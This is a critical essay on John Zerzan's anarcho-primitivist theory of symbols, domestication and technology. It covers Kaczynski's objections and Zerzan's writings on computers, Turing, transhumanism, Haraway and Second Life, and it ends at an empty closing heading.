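# John Zerzan on Digital Life, Virtual Reality and Machine Intelligence

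## Zerzan's theory of symbols, domestication and technology

John Zerzan (born 1943) is an American anarchist writer and a leading exponent of anarcho-primitivism, the view that domination began with farming and specialization and that a free society would resemble those of hunter-gatherers. He studied social and labor history as a graduate student and has been part of the anarchist community in Eugene, Oregon, since 1981. He gained national attention in 1995, when, according to Sherman's *Anarchy in the USA*, the New York Times sent a reporter to Eugene to ask him about the ideas of the Unabomber. The Unabomber, later identified as Ted Kaczynski, killed three people in a bombing campaign against technology. Zerzan was then working as a babysitter and had published two books of essays, *Elements of Refusal* and *Future Primitive*. His writings on computers begin with a 1997 talk at Stanford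 University and continue in the collection *Running on Emptiness* (2002), the magazine essays "The Modern Anti-World" (2004) and "Second-Best Life: Real Virtuality" (2008), and the books *Why Hope?* (2015) and *When We Are Human* (2021).

Zerzan treats the computer as a late stage of a very old process. His objection to screens and simulations rests on a theory about what symbols of any kind do to people. He sets out this theory in two essays in *Running On Emptiness* (Zerzan, 2002): the title essay, dated 1997, and "No Way Out?", which closes the book. Symbolic thought, in this theory, is thinking through things that stand for other things, such as words, numbers, images and clock time. A representation is a symbol, image or simulation that takes the place of direct experience. Presence, its opposite, is direct, bodily contact with people and surroundings. Civilization means the whole order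 of farming, cities, specialized work and symbols, so it includes Bronze Age towns as well as data centers.

### From division of labor to farming

Zerzan's account begins with division of labor, the splitting of work into specialized roles. He holds that for most of the human past, people foraged in small bands with few separate roles and no one in charge. Specialization began in earnest about 40,000 years ago, in the Upper Paleolithic (the last part of the Old Stone Age), but advanced too slowly for anyone to notice. In his view, the shaman was the first specialist, and everyone else lost some of their vitality as the shaman took over ritual and the management of the group's emotions.

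In Zerzan's account, people whose lives were drifting apart now needed culture to hold them together. It developed in the order of time, language, art, number and then agriculture. By time he means the sense of time as a thing in itself, passing and measurable, which draws attention away from the present moment. He distinguishes this from change or sequence. Pavlov's dog learned that food followed the bell without having any consciousness of time. Language helped people coordinate work, but it also made them connect through words rather than directly. Zerzan accepts an estimate by the linguist Mary LeCron Foster that language is perhaps less than 50,000 years old, and he cites patients without speech whose intellect remained strong as evidence that thought doesn't require language. Art recorded membership and status in groups that had begun to fragment. Counting treats unlike things as alike,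 as trade requires, and Zerzan points out that many peoples thought it unlucky to count living creatures.

Farming followed about 10,000 years ago. Zerzan thinks that domesticating plants and animals also tames the people who do it. He blames domestication for private property, organized violence, the subjection of women and most infectious disease. He also blames it for population growth, which he regards as a result of agriculture rather than its cause.

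Zerzan writes at one point that symbols originate in the process of domestication, yet he dates them some 30,000 years before the first crops. These statements are consistent only if domestication includes a wish to control nature that arose long before farming or herding. Zerzan comes close to saying this when he suggests that the earlier period lacked "a shift in our relationship to nature". There is no physical evidence of such a wish, so the step that starts all the others is conjecture. Zerzan himself calls his account of the beginning tentative.

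### How symbols displace what they stand for

Zerzan objects to symbols because they stand in for things and leave out whatever does not fit the sign. Symbols, he writes, "at first mediated reality and then replaced it." A hunter with a word for the herd still meets the herd, but later people deal mostly with words and pictures. As an example of an alternative, Zerzan quotes the science writer James Shreeve, who imagined that Neandertals painted no animals in their caves because the sight of a running herd already moved them enough. Shreeve offers the passage as a meditation, so it illustrates presence but is not evidence that anyone lived that way.

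Zerzan argues that the same process harms the senses. Sight comes to dominate because it works best at a distance, and it suits control because it places viewers outside what they see. Sound surrounds speaker and listener alike. Touch and smell, which need closeness, lose the most. Some of his evidence is weak. He repeats reports that Bushmen, the foragers of the Kalahari, can see four moons of Jupiter with the naked eye and hear a light plane seventy miles away, and he takes accounts of Bushman telepathy from the travel writer Laurens van der Post. Kaczynski (2008), in *The Truth About Primitive Life*, an attack on primitivism written in prison, notes that van der Post's biographer exposed him as a liar and a fraud. The claim that infants develop slowly when nobody holds them is much sounder. It shows that infants need touch, but not that words or pictures reduce touching, and a parent can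 talk to a child while carrying it.

### Tools and technology

Zerzan does not object to simple tools such as stone scrapers. In *Interview--John Zerzan*, from about 1998, he said his "working hypothesis" was that tool use becomes harmful when it involves division of labor. On this view, a device that requires specialists makes its users dependent on them, narrows the specialists' own lives and introduces hierarchy.

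Zerzan (2015) develops the distinction between simple tools and modern technology in "Next What?", an essay in *Why Hope?*. Anyone can potentially make a stone tool, and anyone can see how it works, so simple tools express equality and autonomy. Modern technology expresses dependence on experts, standardization and coldness. Zerzan denies that technology is neutral because he thinks a society builds its values into what it makes. On this definition, a device's size or power matters less than the social arrangement behind it. A phone used only for kindness would still be technology in Zerzan's sense, since no one person could mine the metals, make the chips and run the network.

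The line is clear in extreme cases but harder to draw between them. Even foraging bands had some division of labor. Kaczynski cites an observer of the Mbuti, forest foragers of central Africa, who saw the women haul the firewood and work far longer than the men. In parts of Australia, people inherited rights to goods that they got in trade for quarried stone, so even stone was not always free for anyone to take. Zerzan has trouble with the boundary too. In *A Conversation with John Zerzan on Direct Action, School Shootings, Authenticity, Veganism*, Ishkah asked him in 2021 what would happen to people who depend on medical devices. Zerzan proposed intermediate steps and suggested that pedal power, of the kind that lights a bicycle lamp, might run a respirator. But he had just said that there is hardly any technology without mines, smelters and warehouses. A bicycle needs all of these, and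 a respirator needs more. The idea is humane and perhaps workable as a transitional measure, but it depends on the kind of technology he rejects.

### The million-year gap

The political theorist Saul Newman thinks the idea of a human life outside symbols is incoherent, because language itself creates the illusion of a full presence behind it, and so there is nothing to go back to. When Ishkah read Newman's argument aloud, Zerzan appealed to prehistory in reply. For over a million years, he said, people lived in face-to-face communities without art or number and did quite well. He added that animals also communicate, though probably through signals, which do not represent things as human symbols do.

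Zerzan relies on the archaeologist Thomas Wynn, whose analysis of stone tools from about a million years ago suggested that making them took considerable intelligence. "No Way Out?" adds cooking fires from 1.9 million years ago and seagoing vessels from at least 800,000 years ago. Zerzan contrasts this evidence with the earliest figurines, cave paintings and ritual objects, which he dates to about 40,000 years ago. He concludes that people were intelligent enough to use symbols for nearly a million years before they did so, and suggests they may have refused to seek mastery over nature. His dates vary. The 1997 essay dates the oldest cave art to around 30,000 years ago, and in 2015 Zerzan gave the same figure for symbolic culture as a whole.

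These dates are now much too late. "No Way Out?" asserts that the search for earlier symbols had found nothing. In the year the book came out, *Emergence of Modern Human Behavior* (Henshilwood et al., 2002) described pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa with cross-hatched engravings about 77,000 years old. *Early Middle Stone Age Personal Ornaments from the Bizmoune Cave* (Sehasseh et al., 2021) dated shell beads from Morocco to at least 142,000 years ago. The dates for painting have also moved back. *Narrative Cave Art in Indonesia by 51,200 Years Ago* (Oktaviana et al., 2024) described a scene of a pig and humanlike figures on Sulawesi that is at least that old, and in 2026 researchers reported a hand stencil from the same region at least 67,800 years old. A skeptic can doubt that a bead or a scratched pattern stood for anything, but would find that much harder to argue about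 a painted scene.

The gap remains, at about 960,000 years by Zerzan's figures and roughly 860,000 if the Moroccan beads are counted. Both figures are maximums, because speech leaves no trace, and neither does paint on skin or carving on wood that has rotted. The sea crossings are awkward for his argument because they could as easily be a sign that the crews talked to each other.

The older dates do more damage to Zerzan's claim that symbols led to farming. If symbols appeared 40,000 years ago and farming 10,000 years ago, symbols might plausibly have prepared the way for farming. If people were already wearing beads 142,000 years ago, they went on foraging for some 130,000 years afterwards. Zerzan can reply that the process was very slow, as he says of division of labor. But if people used symbols for that long without giving up foraging, symbols begin to look like at most one condition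 among several for farming, and perhaps not a cause at all.

### Kaczynski's objection

The other criticism, about how hunter-gatherers actually lived, came from Ted Kaczynski. Zerzan had corresponded with him and visited him in jail. Kaczynski shares the wish to bring down industrial society but thinks that primitivists have replaced the myth of progress with a myth of Eden.

Much of Kaczynski's case concerns specific primitivist claims about foragers. Primitivists commonly say that foragers worked two to four hours a day. Kaczynski traces this figure mainly to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who said the Dobe Bushmen of southern Africa worked about 15 hours a week. Those 15 hours covered only hunting and foraging. With food preparation, firewood and other necessary work included, the week came to more than forty hours, and Kaczynski estimates that the Siriono of Bolivia worked well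 over sixty. On equality between the sexes, he collects reports of wife-beating among the Mbuti and of Dobe girls whose families forced them to marry much older men. Foragers did share, but often under strict rules and with much quarreling, and some hid their meat.

The objection is strongest on violence, because Zerzan's claim there is nearly universal. He writes that non-agricultural peoples "knew no organized violence." The only exception he discusses is the Northwest Coast of America, where people took slaves, and he explains it by their tame dogs and tobacco crop. Kaczynski cites hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands who raided rival groups, shot the men and women who could not escape and carried off the children. Rock paintings in eastern Spain show groups of prehistoric hunters fighting with bows. Kaczynski also says that some foragers were peaceful, and that he found no homicide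 in the books he had read on the Mbuti by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, one of Zerzan's main authorities.

Zerzan's direct answer is known only at second hand, because he refused permission to publish the letters in which he gave it. Kaczynski wrote to him in 2003 and 2004, before the essay appeared, and pressed him for evidence of sexual equality. According to Kaczynski, Zerzan sent photocopied pages that he called "obviously not definitive" but representative, and later dismissed the contrary sources as out of date. Zerzan has been more cautious elsewhere. In *Interview--John Zerzan* he agreed that nobody should idealize prehistory, though he still credited foragers with a high degree of sexual equality and no organized violence. Speaking to Ishkah in 2021, he allowed that we cannot know how satisfied prehistoric people were with their lives. He also challenged Kaczynski's position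 in return, arguing that someone who opposes only modern technology has to say whether the Middle Ages would be acceptable.

Writers also disagree about which way of life people preferred when they had a choice. Zerzan points to European colonists who left their settlements to join Native American communities. expressiveegg, in *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life*, a reply to Kaczynski, quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that people who had known that life grew disgusted with civilization and escaped back to the woods. Kaczynski offers the counterexample of Mbuti women, who often married into farming villages, while village women hardly ever married into the Mbuti because they disliked the hardship of the forest. Both sides cite real cases, but neither has a count of how many people made each choice.

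Kaczynski still concedes that nomadic foragers had more personal autonomy and less chronic stress than modern people, and that they could never have damaged the earth on an industrial scale. He also warns that recent foragers had traded with farmers for centuries, which makes them uncertain guides to the distant past. His essay does little to undermine a modest primitivism that claims only that many foragers were freer and more equal than most of their successors.

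The same peoples give less support to Zerzan's theory of symbols, because the Bushmen and the Mbuti talk, sing and dance. Zerzan describes Turnbull's Mbuti as living without religion or culture, but reports in "No Way Out?" that they greet the forest as mother and father. If these peoples are as egalitarian as he believes, they show that a society can have symbols without hierarchy. This suggests that specialization and farming are more likely sources of hierarchy than symbols are. It also separates two complaints that Zerzan usually makes together about a machine such as the computer: that it depends on a vast division of labor, and that it replaces presence with representations.

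## Computers, thinking machines and cyborgs in the writings of 1997 to 2002

Zerzan presented both complaints at Stanford University on April 23, 1997, in a talk at a humanities symposium called Discourse@Networks 200. According to a note printed with the text, his talk was the only dissent in a series that otherwise favored high technology. Zerzan (2006), in *Against Technology*, introduced himself as the "token Luddite," after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and warned that he would offer breadth rather than depth. He does move quickly from Marx to chess to Homer, and much of his evidence is quotation. *Running on Emptiness* reprints the talk along with shorter essays on Star Trek and postmodernism that develop the same ideas.

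### Neutrality and the movement of capital

Zerzan begins by disputing the view that technology is merely a tool, good or bad according to its use. He thinks people who say this usually believe technology is good, and that calling it neutral spares them from having to show it. They can discuss its uses without examining what it is. He connects this to the principle that valid ends require valid means, because applying that principle to a computer involves examining the computer itself. According to Zerzan, Marx also avoided the question. Marx saw that technology is fundamentally division of labor, but then moved on to ask which class should own the machines.

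This is a good argument against a habit of debate, but it doesn't show that technology is harmful. The statement that technology is neutral is a claim about what technology is, and a person could reach it after examining technology closely. What such people privately believe doesn't affect whether they are right. Zerzan's real case against neutrality is that a computer requires a division of labor, whatever its owner does with it.

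Zerzan is blunter about what computers are for. He says people who think of surfing the Net or e-mailing a cousin in Idaho neglect the fact that "the movement of capital is the computer's basic function." He gives no evidence because he thinks the point is obvious. There is some evidence in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), where the computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor wrote that people mainly used computers for "informational housekeeping," such as payrolls, bank balances and lists of debits and credits. But they also listed the orbits of space vehicles, and the earliest electronic computers broke codes and calculated the paths of shells. If "basic function" means original purpose, Zerzan is wrong. His claim is more plausible if he means that commercial use now does most to shape how computers develop, but he doesn't say which he means.

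### Turing's prediction

The talk centers on a sentence by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computers. As Zerzan quotes it, Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century "the use of words in general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Zerzan argues that Turing was predicting a change in how people use words, not that machines would advance so far that people would easily see that they think.

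Zerzan believes Turing's forecast was right, but for a reason Turing probably didn't have in mind. He thinks some fifty years of alienation had made people more like machines, which made it easier to see machines as human. "If machines can be human, humans can be machines," he says. The shrinking distance between the two frightens him.

The quotation is slightly wrong. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in *Mind*, Turing wrote "the use of words and general educated opinion." Replacing "and" with "in" leaves only a change in vocabulary, whereas Turing's wording means that educated people also change their minds, possibly because they have seen better machines.

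The context weakens Zerzan's argument more than the misquotation does. Two sentences earlier, Turing makes the kind of forecast that Zerzan finds missing. It concerns the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a person from a machine by their answers. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play it well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggests why his contemporaries found thinking machines hard to believe in. They had seen thousands of machines, all limited and built for narrow purposes, and had concluded that machines must be like that. On this account, more capable machines would change people's opinions.

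Zerzan's reading is still partly right. Turing calls the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and begins his forecast about how people would use words with "Nevertheless." He expected people to become used to a new way of talking, not to discover the answer.

Elsewhere in the talk, Zerzan observes that the word "alienation" has almost disappeared from the indexes of books, and supposes that the condition has become too banal to discuss. This is awkward, because he then treats both more talk of thinking machines and less talk of alienation as signs of alienation. He also cites a 600 percent rise since 1961 in the suicide rate among Oregonians aged 15 to 19, and a study that found serious depression doubling about every ten years in several developed countries. These alarming figures don't show that people have become machine-like. Depression also couldn't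 keep rising as he expects, because a rate of 5 percent that doubled every decade would pass 100 percent in about 43 years.

### Artificial intelligence in 1997 and 2026

People had begun to speak of thinking machines, and since the machines didn't justify it, Zerzan concluded that the cause had to lie in the people. His argument depends on his judgment of the technology. He said he was no expert, but he recalled promises from the early 1980s that breakthroughs were just around the corner, and he did not think AI had gone very far. "It plays a pretty good game of chess, I guess," he said. Eighteen days later, IBM's Deep Blue won its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This did little to weaken his argument, since a machine that could only play chess was still far from general intelligence.

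By late 2026 his judgment was out of date. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, and it had been open since the late 1970s. Such proofs give people a reason to describe these systems as thinking that has nothing to do with alienation. The everyday meaning of "AI" has also changed with the products people use. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29 percent of US adults named chatbots as the first technology AI brought to mind, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction.

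A narrower claim is still defensible, because solving problems is different from feeling or being alive. Zerzan was especially worried about people who thought that computers live. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious or else hold that the evidence is inconclusive, yet many users attribute psychological properties to them. The chatbots' abilities may not fully explain this, and estrangement might be part of the reason. If so, lonelier people should attribute more of a mind to the same machine. Loneliness is only part of what Zerzan means by estrangement, but psychologists can measure it.

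### Loneliness and minds in machines

The best-known studies are by Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. In the first, chronically lonely people were more inclined to describe technological gadgets as humanlike. In two further studies, participants who were made to feel lonely also humanized other beings more, and bad mood alone did not seem to explain the effect. But those two experiments dealt with supernatural beings and pets, so the evidence that loneliness causes the effect did not come from machines.

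*Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a later online experiment in which Jennifer Bartz and colleagues had 178 people rate devices such as an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand. Lonelier people again gave more humanlike ratings, but anxiety about close relationships predicted the ratings better than loneliness did. Participants who had first thought about someone close to them humanized the devices less than those who had thought about an acquaintance.

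Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the 2008 survey with 885 Americans and found little or no sign of the link. This result deserves more weight than the 2008 one because the sample was much larger and the team had committed to its methods before collecting data. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, accepted it as a failed replication. A reviewer, John Protzko, was most concerned about the low humanlike scores that participants gave overall. The team had reused the gadgets from 2008, and if hardly anyone sees a mind in a gadget, loneliness can make little difference to the scores.

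Xiao and colleagues found that people who thought a gadget was harder to control saw it as more humanlike. That finding fits an explanation based on loneliness less well than it fits Zerzan's complaint that technology makes people dependent on things beyond their control.

Chatbots are a fairer test than alarm clocks because they hold conversations. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues that linked loneliness to humanizing chatbots, feeling connected to them and trusting them. This is only a correlation, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more and so have more chances to see a mind in them.

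Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo, who led a study in which most participants credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness, offers a simpler explanation. TrendWatching quotes Colombatto as saying that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something very different from us has a mind. If so, fluent language can be enough to make people see a mind in a machine, whether or not they are estranged.

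Most people also seem to resist the conclusion that Zerzan feared. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews polls in which most respondents did not believe that current AI has subjective experience, though they did not rule it out for the future. The Waterloo result may look different partly because granting a chatbot some degree of consciousness is a weaker claim than saying outright that it is conscious. People may also say that a chatbot is conscious without really believing it. Loneliness may make some people readier to see minds in machines, but there is little evidence for this. None of these studies tests whether people see minds in machines because they have become machine-like themselves, which is central to Zerzan's explanation.

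### Communication through machines and minds without bodies

Zerzan supports the idea of convergence with remarks by computer scientists. He quotes Licklider's prediction that people will communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face, and adds, "If that isn't estrangement, I don't know what is." The original prediction was bolder, since Licklider and his coauthor Taylor expected this "in a few years." But they supported it with a meeting where the computer supplemented the participants' physical presence rather than replacing it. The participants sat in one room around a square of tables, watched shared screens and moved a pointer with a mouse, and in two days they accomplished what might normally have taken a week.

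Zerzan's worry still has some basis, because Licklider and Taylor also wrote that the group could have been thousands of miles apart and communicated just as well. They asked whether a meeting is productive because people can see the expression in each other's eyes or because they can work on a shared model. They defined communication as "cooperative modeling," which suits engineers planning a project but leaves out most of what friends do when they talk.

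Licklider and Taylor wrote about people communicating with each other through a machine, but many people now talk to the machine itself, which is closer to what Zerzan feared. Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Companion Poll* (2026) classed 36 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 as users of AI companions, compared with 14 percent of those aged 65 and over.

Zerzan quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as calling the brain a three-pound computer made of meat. He had objected to Minsky's work for years. After *Psychology Today* featured Minsky in December 1983, Zerzan wrote to him, predicting that people would one day count "vermin such as you" among the century's worst criminals.

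The longest quotation comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote for *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and the body. Moravec imagines people gradually replacing their mental processes with purchased programs until their thinking is free of any body. Zerzan says that this requires no comment, but his quotation leaves out the next sentence of *Pigs in Cyberspace*, in which Moravec (1992) says that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human." Moravec also writes that a person begins to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, so a human mind copied into a computer would need a simulated body to stay sane.

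Moravec and Zerzan therefore agree that a human being needs at least the experience of having a body, but disagree about whether it would be bad to stop being human. Zerzan also passes over the part of the essay that best supports his view of computers and capital. Moravec's minds give up their simulated bodies because they compete in a market for memory and computing time. Simulating a body takes a lot of both, and minds that produce too little shrink and disappear.

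The essay also contains an example of the attitude that Zerzan describes. Moravec writes that a chess program's consciousness is "pure chess," though nothing that chess programs could do in 1992 obliged anyone to call them conscious. But his view need not be a symptom of estrangement. He thought of a mind as a pattern that could exist on different kinds of hardware, and someone with that theory could reach the same conclusion under any social conditions.

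### Data, the cyborg and postmodernism

Zerzan had already described the convergence in his 1994 essay "Why I Hate Star Trek," using the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, Data's apparent electrical faults turn out to be dreams, which the program presents as a marvelous development. Zerzan finds this hideous because he thinks giving human feelings to a machine celebrates the technology that debases feeling in people. He adds that the human characters are so lifeless that they are almost interchangeable. The complaint is entertaining but weak evidence, because viewers can care about a fictional android played by a human actor without believing anything about real machines.

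In the Stanford talk, Zerzan blames postmodernism for leaving people defenseless against technology. He means the late twentieth-century thought, associated with the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, that distrusts overall accounts of history and the search for origins. He argues that people who give up trying to understand society as a whole cannot judge where technology is taking it, and that if they also stop asking about origins, they cannot see that technology had a beginning and might have an end. He calls postmodernism "a great accomplice to technology" and cites Lyotard's remark that data banks are the new nature as an example of open approval of technology.

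A 2001 essay, "How Postmodernism Greases the Rails for the Cyborg Future," extends the charge to Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. Haraway uses the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, as an image for a new kind of politics. Zerzan quotes her admission that cyborgs are the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and complains that she remains just as enthusiastic about them. But Haraway (1985), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, answers this complaint in the next sentence: "But illegitimate offspring are often exceedingly unfaithful to their origins." She means that a technology's origins don't determine what people can do with it.

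Haraway's answer is incomplete because her metaphor about children doesn't show that computers can escape the purposes of armies and companies. Zerzan also holds that the division of labor behind a machine remains no matter who uses it. Anarchists have since published his own talk on the web, which gives Haraway some support, but Zerzan could reply that the web still mostly serves capital even though it carries his speech against it.

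The charge that Haraway is uncritical is wrong, however. She calls the new machines deadly and writes about the human pain they cause in Detroit and Singapore. She wants her readers to see a cyborg world from two perspectives at once, as the final imposition of "a grid of control on the planet" and as a world where people might not fear their kinship with animals and machines. Twelve years before the Stanford talk, she described something like Zerzan's convergence: "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." Their real disagreement is about the past. Zerzan wants to recover a lost wholeness, while Haraway rejects the story of an original unity and says that her cyborg "would not recognize the Garden of Eden."

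Other theorists whom Zerzan might have counted as postmodern also criticized Moravec. Salon's (1999) review of N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* described how Hayles, who drew on the philosopher Jacques Derrida among others, questioned Moravec's motives. She suggested that the fascination with the posthuman reveals more about how people think of the self than about any real developments in biology. Her view is close to Zerzan's reading of Turing.

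### The Unabomber and John Brown

Zerzan wants to dismantle technology. He admires the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who argued in the 1940s that reason had become biased toward distance and control. But they also thought that a society that did not subdue nature would remain at its mercy. Zerzan disagrees, citing newer research on prehistory as evidence that people lived well without subduing nature. The doubts about his picture of foragers therefore weaken this argument too. He concludes that technology is inevitable only if people do nothing about it.

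Zerzan ends the talk by comparing the Unabomber to John Brown, the abolitionist whom Virginia hanged in 1859 after his armed raid on Harpers Ferry. If there is a future, Zerzan says, people may come to see the Unabomber as someone who, like Brown, "tried to save us." Kaczynski was then in jail awaiting trial. The bombings had also wounded 23 people. The first person they killed, Hugh Scrutton, owned a computer store.

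Zerzan had been more guarded in "Whose Unabomber?" (1995). He objected that mailing bombs was too random because children or mail carriers could easily die, and said such collateral harm was not justifiable. But he also called the designers of new technology "little Eichmanns" and asked whether it was unethical to try to stop them. When he made the comparison with Brown, he left out his objection to mail bombs. He also assumed that developing modern technology is a wrong comparable to slavery, which he needed to prove.

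Other anarchists condemned the bombings. Zerzan's 1995 essay quotes Wayne Price of the anarchist paper *Love and Rage*, who called the Unabomber "a murderer dragging noble ideas through the mud." Judi Bari of the radical environmental group Earth First! called the bomber a sociopath. Zerzan dismissed such critics, and in a short 1997 piece he told anarchists that it was time to pick a side.

Zerzan's writings do not seem to have inspired Kaczynski's campaign. According to the encyclopedia article *John Zerzan*, a 2021 study by Sean Fleming found that Kaczynski did not read Zerzan until after sending his manifesto to the newspapers. In 2014 Zerzan said that he and Kaczynski were no longer on terms, and he also expressed disapproval of Individuals Tending Towards the Wild, a Mexican group that drew on Kaczynski's example.

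## "The Modern Anti-World" and the essay on Second Life, 2004 to 2008

Zerzan wrote two essays about simulation for *Green Anarchy*, a Eugene magazine where he was a contributing editor. "The Modern Anti-World" appeared in issue 18 (2004) and "Second-Best Life: Real Virtuality" in issue 25 (2008). He reprinted both in his essay collection *Twilight of the Machines* (2008). The 2004 essay is mostly about civilization and mentions computers only briefly, but it explains why he later took an online world such as Second Life so seriously.

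### A world with nothing outside it

In "The Modern Anti-World" (2004), Zerzan argues that only one civilization is left, "a single global domestication machine." He says worldwide production and trade wear away local customs, and almost nothing, including nature, remains outside the system. He traces this to the beginnings of farming and says that at each stage since, people have depended more on technology and got back less than they put in.

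The phrase "anti-world" appears only in the title, so readers have to infer its meaning from the argument. Zerzan quotes the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, who wrote that we have no memory of a world that holds us in its bosom. Zerzan replies that the earth was such a place for two million years before civilization. A world, in this sense, is somewhere people belong. An anti-world would then be the order that replaced it, which surrounds people as completely as the earth did but gives them no home. "Breaking Point?", a 2006 essay in the same collection, supports this reading, because Zerzan calls the course of modern degradation "deworlding" there.

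Zerzan describes computer simulation as "the latest advance in representation." He thinks symbols have become so dominant that people take for granted that the mind doesn't need the body, and simulation offers them fantasies of power without a body. He also expects the growth of symbols to undermine itself, because each image or text means less as they multiply. People begin to doubt them and may eventually turn against all representation. He sees early signs of this in illiteracy and in cynicism about stories. It is doubtful that distrust of some symbols would lead people to reject them all, since a person who stops believing advertisements can still enjoy novels.

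Near the end of the essay, Zerzan writes that the choice at the beginning of history was, as it is now, "that of presence versus representation." Two years later, in "Breaking Point?", he writes that "there never was a moment of choosing," because life changes through many small shifts that nobody notices. The later statement fits better with his account of a slow, unnoticed specialization, but it makes his politics harder to put into practice. People can give up a habit they never chose only after they notice it, and by his account they don't notice these shifts.

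### Feenberg's and Abram's alternatives

Much of the 2004 essay attacks writers who, in Zerzan's view, describe the damage well but refuse to reject technology. He quotes one of them, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, as saying that technology is not a value to choose for or against but "a challenge to evolve and multiply worlds without end," and dismisses the remark as empty evasiveness. *John Zerzan's Twilight of the Machines* (2009), a review in the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, which used to publish him, complained that he almost never discusses the arguments of the works he quotes, and his treatment of Feenberg is a good example.

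In *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg agrees with Zerzan that technology is not neutral, because powerful groups build their interests into it. But he argues that several designs are usually technically workable, and the choice among them depends on who has influence. Owners, officials and technical professions have had far more influence than ordinary citizens, so he wants to open the design process to more people.

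Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, supports this with two historical examples. In 1844, opponents of a British factory bill warned that shorter hours for women and children would be fatal to trade. Regulation passed anyway, industry adapted, and machine designers came to assume a more skilled workforce. In the United States, about 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents between 1816 and 1852 while boilermakers and shipowners resisted regulation. The accident rate fell dramatically once the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves. Engineers had given Congress detailed recommendations in 1837, so politics delayed safer boilers more than ignorance did.

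Feenberg's example closest to Zerzan's concerns is the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company distributed to subscribers for looking up information. Many used it mainly for anonymous chat, seeking amusement, companionship and sex. Feenberg thinks they turned a cold machine into a warm medium. Zerzan could reply that people who wanted company got typed messages from strangers. Both descriptions are accurate, because users can change what a network is for and still meet only through representations.

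In "Breaking Point?", Zerzan accuses the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who also called for democratic control of technology, of avoiding the question of why such control has never come about. Feenberg asks almost the same question, why a century of struggle has not brought democracy into technical life. He concludes that people have used technology to suppress democracy, rather than that technology rules it out.

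Feenberg's cases refute the idea that technology follows a fixed path. They are weaker against Zerzan's objection to division of labor, because a safer steamboat still needs miners, foundry workers and engineers. Feenberg thinks specialists can work together as equals, and points to the collegiality of the old craft guilds. The guilds are at least evidence that specialized work need not take the form of a modern factory, though they too had masters and apprentices.

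Zerzan is just as severe with David Abram, whose book *The Spell of the Sensuous* examines how people lost contact with the living world. Abram suggests at the end that technological civilization must sooner or later "accept the invitation of gravity" and settle back into the land. Zerzan calls this astoundingly irresponsible because he thinks the book should logically end in a call to oppose that civilization.

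But Abram had stated a different conclusion in his preface, which Reading and Walking's *David Abram, The Spell of the Sensuous* quotes. The preface holds that people are human only in contact with what is not human, and that they need not renounce their technologies but must renew their acquaintance with the sensuous world. Elsewhere in the book, Abram calls direct sensuous reality "the sole solid touchstone" for people whose experience is full of electronic images. His position is consistent if people can keep both the technology and the contact. Zerzan thinks they can't, because the technology destroys what they would be in contact with. He treats this disagreement about facts as a failure of nerve on Abram's part.

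### Second Life as an escape

In *Second-Best Life*, Zerzan (2008) applies these ideas to Second Life, an online world that the company Linden Lab opened in 2003. Users move through it as avatars, figures that represent them, and make most of the houses, clothes and scenery. Zerzan calls it virtual reality, although users see it on an ordinary computer screen, without a headset.

Zerzan pairs "Second Life" with "Born Again" and treats both as escapes from a worsening reality. For a few dollars, a user can have an avatar that will never grow old, bored or overweight. Zerzan compares this to the supernatural consolations of religion, which in his view also substitute for a better life. The comparison fits the ageless avatar better than it fits the social side of Second Life, where the other people are alive and can argue or leave. He also gives no evidence that users had worse lives than people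 who stayed away. He relies on the journalist Wade Roush of *Technology Review* for the claim that Second Life is less lonely than ordinary life.

Zerzan also objects to Second Life because "nothing wild exists there, only what serves human consumption." A real wood contains beetles and fungi that nobody put there and that live for themselves. In Second Life, somebody made every tree or the program that produces it. The same is true of a furnished room, so the harm depends on how much such places keep people out of the woods.

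His argument about control is more original. He starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how modern power shifted from a sovereign's commands to discipline, which works by watching and training people. Zerzan agrees that surveillance has reached an unprecedented level, but he sees "a more profound stage of control" in technology that changes experience itself. Instead of having police keep people out of a field, the designer of a virtual world can leave the field out, and nobody will miss it. Users take part in this control by helping to build the world and paying to maintain it, and Zerzan calls the result self-domestication. He identifies a real power but overstates its reach in 2008, since anyone who disliked Second Life could log off.

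### Remedies for earlier remedies

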